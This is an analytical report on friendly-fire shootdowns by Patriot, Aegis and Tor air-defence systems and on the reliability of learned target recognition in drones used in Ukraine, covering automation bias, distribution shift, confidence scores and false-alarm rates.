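Two days after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot mistakenly fired a missile at a Patriot battery. A warning system had indicated that a radar was targeting the aircraft, and the pilot took it for an enemy radar. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

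The pilot did almost exactly what the imaginary munition did to the allied battalion on the coast, wrongly inferring from a real signal that an enemy was present. The argument for keeping people in control depends on their ability to see when instructions do not suit the situation. This pilot did not see that the instructions were unsuitable, having to decide at night or at a distance from the radar truck while believing that a missile might be on its way.

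Robert Riggs, an American television reporter with the battery, witnessed the attack. In an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he also described a computer that kept creating false targets and operators who had to wonder about them. The crews were evidently used to false alarms by then, which makes the next accident less surprising.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that targets would be checked again before a Patriot fired. The system could still track and classify targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

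On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala, in central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported his jet to the battalion's command post as an Iraqi missile, and the post recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made all three crews more confident, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which described a summary of Central Command's investigation. Two missiles hit the jet and killed White.

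The crews' agreement was weaker evidence than they thought. They were using the same type of equipment to watch the same piece of sky, so the same problem could mislead all of them at once.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Because of the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado, this routine order could now cause a launch, and the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready. NBC News reports a finding in the same summary that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status, which fits Hawley's account.

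The accounts differ on what the system had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile, but the summary does not explain how. In Hawley's version, there was no missile, only a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The new PAC-3 interceptor flew to the predicted spot and switched on its own seeker, which was searching for a ballistic missile but detected an F/A-18 that happened to be there.

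An Army report on the war said that interference between systems may have contributed to the friendly fire, according to the Arms Control Association. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed how this could happen. Two similar radars in the same mode can track one aircraft at once. A radar measures distance by timing its own echoes. If it picks up an echo of the other radar's pulse instead, the timing is wrong, and each microsecond of error changes the measured distance by 150 metres. This can create a "ghost" that moves like a missile. An analyst quoted by MIT Technology Review said that the Army had not anticipated such conflicts between neighbouring batteries and had used the batteries in ways it had never trained for in peacetime. Postol offered his mechanism as a guess, and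 the public evidence does not confirm it, but if it is right, the condition the Army had not planned for was too many Patriots close together.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) would have been little help in recognizing a false radar track, because an object that does not exist cannot answer a challenge, and crews would not expect a ballistic missile to answer one either.

The press accounts of the investigation do not give the number of seconds the crews had, only that they had to launch quickly. The pilot, White, radioed that he had seen the missiles launch and tried to evade them. His father said that they destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. He would have had less than ten seconds to realise that missiles had launched, that he had not intended the launch,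 and that the target was not a missile. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, and Central Command announced that it would discipline no one.

The F/A-18 case is the closest so far to a weapon firing on its own in a situation its operators had not foreseen. Several people were watching, and one gave the order that released the missile, but according to Hawley nobody decided to fire.

### What the 2003 figures support

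The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war and named three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF, the system for identifying friendly aircraft, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, airborne radar and naval air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days.

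The board rounded that last comparison to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a ratio that explains how a very accurate classifier can still be dangerous. Suppose the software wrongly labels a friendly flight as a missile once in 10,000 flights. Over 41,000 flights, that makes about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the objects labeled as missiles on the crews' screens would be friendly aircraft. In a massive attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same software would hardly ever be wrong when it labeled something a missile.

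How reliable Patriot was in 2003 depends on what one divides by. The two shootdowns give very different rates:

| Counted per | Total in the war | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition flight | About 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Battery-day | 1,620 to 1,860 | About 1 in 800 to 1 in 930 |
| Engagement | 11 | 2 in 11, or 18% |

The number of battery-days is a range because the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 54 batteries, while the Defense Science Board gives up to 62. The board also suggests that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation even lower.

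These figures measure different things, and none is simply the failure rate. A pilot might care about the rate per flight, but many of those flights presumably never came near a Patriot. Hawley's figure of two in eleven is closer to what a crew needs to know, which is how often the system is wrong when it is about to fire. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on so few cases. If the eleven engagements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 52%, but they were not independent, because the batteries used the same software, had the same training and fought in the same war.

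The averages also combine periods with different operating rules. The batteries kept their launchers ready for only the first days of the invasion, then put them on standby. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew permission to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Most of the 41,000 flights may well have taken place under these tighter rules, so the rate for unrestricted operation was probably higher than the averages suggest.

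The defence against missiles worked. The Army counts nine hits in nine engagements, and the Defense Science Board accepts eight as successes and the ninth as probable. Crews or software also correctly left some missiles alone. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson who said that Patriots did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land. The three deaths were not necessary for the nine successes, because the two IFF failures on the Tornado and the confusion over "ready" did nothing to help stop those missiles. Stopping them may still have outweighed the deaths, since the missiles might have hit troops or towns.

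### Trust, training and what the Army changed

After the war, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can do so reliably. People watch poorly when nothing happens for hours, and when something does happen, they first have to work out what the system has been doing, which takes up most of the minute. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system.

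He blames the Army for making this worse. Convinced by the 1991 war that Patriot was a success, it reduced its crews' experience and training. Much of that confidence was probably misplaced. The military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80% in 1991, but GAO later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the dispute over those numbers, which was still going eight years after the war. Crews learned to trust a system whose main success was in doubt, which is an example of what psychologists call automation bias.

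Hawley reports that training before 2003 consisted largely of rote drills, and that instructors rated crews on whether they carried out the procedures. This training made crews brittle in the same way as the software, with nothing to fall back on in a situation the drills had not covered.

Hawley warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, which an investigator later told him had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq. The Army ignored his advice, so he is not a neutral observer, but the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. His account is weaker on whether better training would have prevented the shootdowns. A tactical director who had practised with launchers on standby in automatic mode would probably have known what "ready" did. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes and no wider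 picture of the airspace, and might have fired however much training they had. Hawley says that researchers in his field are good at predicting the kinds of error, but not their number or timing.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. It added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question how the system had classified a track. It also gave battalion command posts satellite radios to reach the headquarters that identify aircraft, and improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors.

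As of 2017, Hawley thought that much remained undone. Training had not become substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when operators met something they had not trained for. The Air Force also still controlled Patriot's permission to fire. This gives aircraft more protection, but Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to ask when ballistic missiles are incoming. He would keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

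### Reports since 2022

Patriot crews have since fired in two wars with crowded skies, in Ukraine and in the Gulf. The most serious report of a misidentification concerns a Ukrainian F-16 that crashed on 26 August 2024 during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. Oliynyk (2025), in the Ukrainian news report *WSJ*, relays a Wall Street Journal column's claim that a Patriot shot the plane down. According to the column's sources, this happened because Link 16, a data link that helps units tell friends from enemies, was disabled on the Patriots given to Ukraine. If so, the battery that hit the Tornado had a similar handicap.

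Ukraine has not confirmed that a Patriot shot down its F-16. Two senior American military officials told the New York Times that friendly fire from a Patriot was unlikely, according to the Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* (2024). Breaking Defense's *Ukraine’s lost F-16* (2024) examined another theory, that flying debris hit the jet. All these accounts depend on unnamed sources, and the case is too uncertain to add to the two from 2003.

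Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another Patriot accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 instead. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down a U.S. F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Pilots can evidently shoot down friendly aircraft too, but these losses don't show that they do so more often than Patriots, because nobody has published how many chances each had.

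A Patriot probably caused harm in Bahrain on 9 March 2026, when an explosion over a residential district injured 32 people. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) used video of the launch and images of the damage to conclude with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor had flown over the area and that its explosion at low altitude caused most of the destruction. Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had hit an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Bahrain Blast Linked to Likely US-Run Patriot Missile*. Neither Bahrain nor the United States has published evidence of a drone.

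Even if Bahrain is right, the system could have classified its target correctly and the result could still have been bad for the people below. The interceptor took a low path, while the missile launched before it took a steep one. No evidence suggests that Patriot mistook a friendly object for an enemy, and it is unclear whether the crew or the software chose when to fire.

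## Crews who approve the shot: Iran Air 655, Flight PS752 and USS Gettysburg

Requiring a person to approve every shot would not prevent every accident like those of 2003. The crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the shot, and crews made the same mistake over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Tehran in 2020 and the Red Sea in 2024. Each time, somebody decided that a harmless aircraft was attacking and launched missiles at it. The missiles killed 466 people on two airliners and nearly killed four American aviators. Because a person chose every target, none of the weapons was acting as an autonomous weapon system. The cases therefore can't show how often such systems go wrong, but they help show how much protection a person's approval gives.

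### Iran Air 655 and the Aegis tapes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its regular run to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that served both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

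The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded the data behind its operators' screens. Investigators could therefore compare the data with what people had said at the time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the differences:

| | Aegis recording | What the captain heard |
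|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Falling, in the last reports before he fired |
| IFF reply | Only Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode 2, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles from the centre line | Off the usual airliner route and moving into position to attack |

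The wrong IFF reply probably has a technical explanation. An operator had used a separate device to challenge the airliner as it left the runway. The device picked up replies from only one area, which had to be moved by hand to follow the target, and the operator left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered. The operator took the reply for the airliner's and announced an F-14. Aegis never linked that reply to the airliner.

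The altitude reports are harder to explain. As the airliner came within about 15 nautical miles, an operator began calling out that it was descending, although the screen at that position would have shown it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist sent by the Navy to advise the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the operator was already sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. The investigators also considered that the operator might have called out only the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

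The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports of a descent without checking them, though the correct altitude was on a screen in front of him. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude.

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft. He used some of that time well, holding fire past the 20 nautical miles at which he had planned to shoot because the ship had detected no fighter radar. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The crew also sent repeated warnings on two emergency frequencies, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen. Waiting until the airliner was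 about ten miles away gained the captain roughly a minute and a half. In that time, a gun jammed, the ship turned so sharply that books fell off the desks, and the only important new information was the false report that the airliner was descending.

The crew also seem to have given too little weight to how common airliners were. Airlines had scheduled ten flights out of Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while investigators listed eight F-14 patrols from there over the previous week or so. On an ordinary day, a departing aircraft was roughly ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. The gun battle made an F-14 more likely, because Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April, but it would have had to shift the odds tenfold to make the two equally likely. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so the timetable the crew consulted seemed to suggest that the aircraft was not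 an airliner.

### Whether the errors mattered

The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. It also found that nobody on board had been negligent. The only penalty was a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, and the defence secretary withdrew it.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the errors had probably not decided the outcome. Even with the right altitude and no report of an F-14, he wrote, the captain would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying straight at him and did not answer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself had at first wrongly told the public that the plane was diving and outside its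 corridor.

The errors probably did matter. The captain had already held his fire once because the evidence was incomplete, and the report of a dive seemed to supply what was missing. The general in charge of Central Command thought this report "may have been pivotal", and the investigators called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Crowe is right on the narrower point that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Its data on the airliner's movements were correct, but they did not show that the aircraft was an airliner.

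The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and had no fighter radar switched on. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. Human judgment therefore succeeded on one ship and failed on another, but the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

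### Flight PS752 and a launcher that pointed the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and prepared for a counterattack. It put air-defence units near Tehran's international airport on high alert but left the airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off at 6:12 a.m. An operator of a Tor-M1, a mobile launcher with its own radar, fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 176 people on board.

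Iran's explanation begins with a misaligned launcher. The crew of a mobile launcher has to align it at each new position so that the system can convert a target's direction relative to the vehicle into a compass direction. DW reports that the Iranian investigators found an error of 107 degrees. According to World of Aviation, the aircraft was flying on a heading of 309 degrees and the launcher showed 56, which matches that error because 309 plus 107 is 416, or 56 degrees past a full circle. An airliner climbing away to the north-west therefore appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

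The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre and got no reply. Iranian procedures did not allow him to fire without an answer. According to the Iranian report, as quoted by OPSGROUP, an organisation that advises flight crews, he fired at 02:44:41 UTC (06:14:41 in Tehran). That was less than three minutes after take-off, and he must have had even less time to decide, because he first had to detect the aircraft and try to call the centre.

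Most of this account depends on Iran, which controlled the evidence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) found the misalignment scenario plausible but noted that Iran had given no evidence for it. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the work of a team with access to classified intelligence, judged a misalignment likely but concluded that it should not have been enough to cause the shootdown.

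Its main reason was the other flights. FlightGlobal reports that the Iranians traced the misalignment to a move at 4:54 a.m., and that four airliners took off between 5:00 and 5:39. If the launcher was operating, those aircraft should also have seemed to come from the wrong direction, and nobody fired at them. Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadian team doubted this, given how high the alert was. If the team is right, the operator had probably asked his superiors about earlier flights, and they had missed several chances to notice that airliners leaving a known airport were appearing in the wrong place. The team found no evidence that anyone had jammed the link to the coordination centre, but thought too much traffic could have overloaded it.

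A person who approves shots cannot correct a false direction using only the screen that shows it. The operator needed information from elsewhere, such as a list of departures or a reply from the centre. An automatic launcher with the same alignment error would have had the same false direction. But a launcher that physically could not fire without the centre's permission would not have fired, so in this case a mechanical lock would have been a better safeguard than the operator's discretion. The drawback is that an enemy who cut the link to the centre would also disable the launcher.

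### USS Gettysburg and the missing replies

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

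The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement the carrier group was fighting. The mistake was plausible because the carrier group had attacked Houthi targets hours earlier and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. That night, the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

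Several systems that could have identified the jets were in poor condition:

- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies to tracks.
- The Link 16 data link had repeatedly dropped out. It was down for about three hours that evening, until a little over two hours before the shots.
- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
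- The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems.

The last two come from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which also quotes a Navy officer as saying that the IFF defect was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. It was therefore a common-mode failure. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

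The crew on duty did not know about the IFF fault. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new team had taken over while the jets were returning, and the jets appeared on the team's screens as unknown contacts. Some of the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the missing warning could have mattered. Suppose that, before anyone considers IFF, a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. If working equipment gets a reply from 99 friendly jets in 100, a contact that doesn't reply has about a 1% chance of being friendly. If faulty equipment gets a reply from only half of friendly jets, that chance is 33%. A crew that nobody had warned about the fault could therefore reason quite well from "no reply" and still badly underestimate the chance that the contact was friendly.

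The crew also had little practice with the rest of the carrier group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group, although the cruiser was in charge of its air defence. The cruiser took no part in planning that day's strikes. During the evening, the carrier's staff changed the plan and reassigned strike jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain enough that he called his superiors. After the shooting started, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

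Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and that action at several other levels could have prevented it. The Navy had already relieved him of command in January 2025. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, too little challenge from the crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, but leaves out the equipment. This omission is misleading because the investigators counted the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, and the published accounts do not establish how many seconds the captain had to decide.

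### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists have produced both errors in flight simulators since the 1990s by giving volunteers a computer aid that is usually right and then letting it fail. Such experiments can include a group that does the same task unaided, a comparison that isn't possible for a real shootdown. However, the volunteers are not trained crews who believe they have a minute to live, so the results may not apply fully to real shootdowns.

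Accidents are often poor evidence of automation bias, because accepting a machine's output is a mistake only if the person had some way to check it. The Gettysburg is the strongest of the three cases. The investigators blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology when "multiple data points" should have led them to conclude that the jets were friendly. Even so, the failure to pass on the news about the IFF fault may explain the error as much as over-reliance does. The launcher operator in Tehran evidently believed a false display, but it is unclear what else he could have checked once the coordination centre had failed to answer.

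On the Vincennes, by contrast, the system displayed the correct altitude, but the crew believed a colleague who contradicted it. Training people to distrust their equipment could therefore make some accidents more likely. The crew needed to trust the altitude on the screen and distrust the IFF reply from the separate device, which required knowing how each worked.

### Human approval as a second check

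If software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and an operator with separate information catches nine out of ten mistakes, one friendly aircraft in 10,000 is still in danger. If the operator has only the software's display, the figure stays close to one in 1,000. It can also rise, because people make mistakes of their own, as the Vincennes crew did with the altitude.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air-defence systems and several shootdowns, including those of the two airliners. It argues that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that better training is necessary but not sufficient. This description of operators' roles fits the Patriot crews better than the crew of the Vincennes, who were busy and made their worst mistakes in tasks they did by hand or by voice. The official recommendations after 1988 included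 showing altitude on the large screens and adding an IFF device that would follow the target automatically. Those changes would automate the supporting work but leave the decision to fire with the captain.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) argues for giving machines more authority. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, thinks policy-makers overrate human judgment and wrongly assume there will be time to use it. The paper opens with an invented attack in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer while its Aegis system waits for an operator's permission to fire. The story proves nothing by itself, but the danger of responding too late is real, as the deaths on the Stark showed.

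The three shootdowns give this view limited support. Removing the person would have prevented the false altitude report on the Vincennes. But an automatic system might still have shot down the airliner, depending on its rules. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached without answering would have destroyed it too. In Tehran and on the Gettysburg, the data were wrong or missing before anyone decided to fire, so an automatic system with the same inputs might well have fired, perhaps sooner.

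It is also hard to tell how often human approval prevents a mistaken shot, because investigators write long reports about shootdowns but seldom about decisions not to fire. More than 30 American warships had fought in the Red Sea campaign by late 2025, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg accident. Nobody has published a count of the friendly or civilian aircraft that crews examined and decided not to shoot at. The Sides's captain decided not to fire in 1988, and his decision is on record only because another ship fired. The inquiry's timeline, from which the Navy removed some passages, records no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes that the aircraft was an airliner.

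## Learned target recognition and the drones used in Ukraine

Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis sort objects using rules engineers wrote about speed, heading and the reply to a radio challenge. These rules suit objects crossing an open sky, but they are little help with the kind of problem a drone over Ukraine has to solve, such as telling a howitzer under a camouflage net from a tractor beside a barn. Developers therefore train drone software on labelled pictures instead, which makes its mistakes much harder to foresee.

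### A specification made of pictures

Anyone can read Phalanx's three short tests and work out which friendly aircraft would meet them, but an image recogniser has no such list of tests to read.

To make one, developers collect pictures and label each as a tank, a lorry, a person and so on. A neural network, in effect a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, turns each picture into a guess at the label. The first guesses are random. After each batch of pictures, a program measures how wrong the guesses were and changes every number slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. In symbols, training searches for the numbers θ that minimise

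(1/N) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of the N pictures, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's guess and L is the penalty for a wrong guess.

The total penalty covers only the pictures that somebody collected, and nobody writes down what a tank is. If most of the tanks in those pictures stand in mud, a network that responds partly to mud may get a lower penalty, and training will then favour it. The developers can print out all of the trained network's numbers, but they cannot tell from them which objects it will mistake for a tank. The weapon's specification is still finite, but it now consists of examples, and it has gaps wherever there are few examples.

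*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift from hand-written rules to training on data in the software that advises commanders. It also identifies a benefit, which is that developers can retrain such software when circumstances change.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video demonstration from October 2020, in which an executive of a military sensor company showed off an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. An engineer writing rules by hand would be unlikely to produce that error, and so would be unlikely to think of looking for it.

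### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is what engineers call a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A recogniser's test score measures its performance on pictures like those in the test, so the score may no longer apply if the pictures change.

The simplest shift is a change in the mix of familiar conditions, which can matter a great deal, as with the Maven Smart System. Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, is a decision-support system built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and radar data, labels objects and proposes targets for people to approve. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below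 30%.

If a fifth of the pictures behind the 60% came from bad conditions and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% right in good conditions, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 67.5 = 60. In a winter when 70% of the pictures came from bad conditions, the same software would get about 41% right (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 67.5). The figures are more than two years old and image recognition has improved since, so they are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy, but the gap between good and bad conditions has probably persisted.

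If somebody has measured a shift like this, a crew can stop trusting the software in bad weather. A shift that nobody has measured is worse. Popular Science's article on a report about data problems in autonomous weapons, by Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for people. If that never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

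An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph road sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode read the limit as 85 and sped up. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition in Russian drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

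Developers mostly respond by collecting more pictures and retraining. Ukraine's defence ministry has a training set of 5 million labelled battlefield frames and keeps adding to it. Frames from the same video are nearly alike, so the set covers far fewer than 5 million situations, though all of them come from the war in which the weapons are used. Retraining also takes time. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. During that week, the new type is outside the specification of every sensor in the network.

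### Confidence scores

A recogniser usually attaches a confidence score to each label, such as "tank, 94%". This score could serve as a safeguard if the weapon held its fire or referred the decision to its operator when the score was low.

In a common design, a network's score for a label shows only how that label compares with the others on its list. The network first gives each label a raw number. It then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each number and divides each result by the total of the results, so that the shares add up to 100%. Raw numbers of 5 for a tank, 2 for a lorry and 1 for empty ground become 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. Raw numbers of −3, −6 and −7 become the same percentages, because only the differences between them matter. The network can therefore score "tank" at 94% even if it has found very little sign of any of the three. If the camera is pointing at a combine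 harvester and the list has no label for one, the full 100% is still divided among tanks, lorries and empty ground.

Engineers call scores calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels with a score of 90% are correct. They can check this only on pictures whose correct labels they know. Scores that were calibrated on the test pictures can be far off in a new place, where the crew won't have the correct labels to compare them with.

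In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment with targeting software. According to Air Force Times, the software was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. An officer who took that score at face value would have expected 10 wrong labels in every 100, but about 75 were wrong. Ignoring labels scored below 80%, for example, would have stopped few of these errors if most scores were near 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He may well have been right, but the distinction matters little to a crew, because the data largely determine what a trained algorithm does.

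In familiar conditions, scores help people decide which alarms to look at first. Developers can also train a separate check for unfamiliar pictures, but its reliability is limited by how well they guess what those pictures will look like.

### False alarms when real targets are rare

A single accuracy figure such as Maven's 60% counts missed targets and false alarms together, though their consequences are very different. The number of false alarms a crew gets also depends on how common real targets are.

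Suppose an area has 1,000 objects, 10 of them military, and a recogniser finds 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones (0.05 × 990), so about 15% of its alarms are correct. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, because it labels about 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate by the same measure.

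The same recogniser looks much better where there is more to find:

| Military objects among 1,000 | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Patriot's software had the same difficulty in 2003, when friendly flights greatly outnumbered missiles. If a drone attacks whatever its software flags first, about 85 in 100 first attacks would hit the wrong thing in the conditions of the table's top row, compared with about 5 in 100 in those of the bottom row. If a commander tries such a drone on a trench line full of enemy vehicles and then sends it to search a town, the conditions shift from those of the bottom row towards those of the top, and a larger share of first attacks would hit the wrong thing.

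A drone that mistakes a harvester for a target will probably make the same mistake when it films the harvester again a second later in the same light, much as the Patriot crews confirmed one another's false missile. Requiring two looks to agree would therefore probably remove fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent, in which case about 8 right alarms and only 2 or 3 wrong ones would remain.

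Ukraine's defence ministry states that its system for analysing drone video detects 70% of the enemy equipment in the footage and takes 2.2 seconds for each piece. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said automatic targeting can capture less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Both estimates may be right, since analysing video from above is a different task from guiding a drone onto a hidden gun. Neither source gives the number of false alarms, which people near a target would most need to know.

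### Who picks the target

Most of the drones in Ukraine that people call AI drones use terminal guidance, software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight after a person has chosen the target.

Jamming is the main reason drones in Ukraine use learned target recognition. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by a video link, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that pilots often lose the signal just before impact, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

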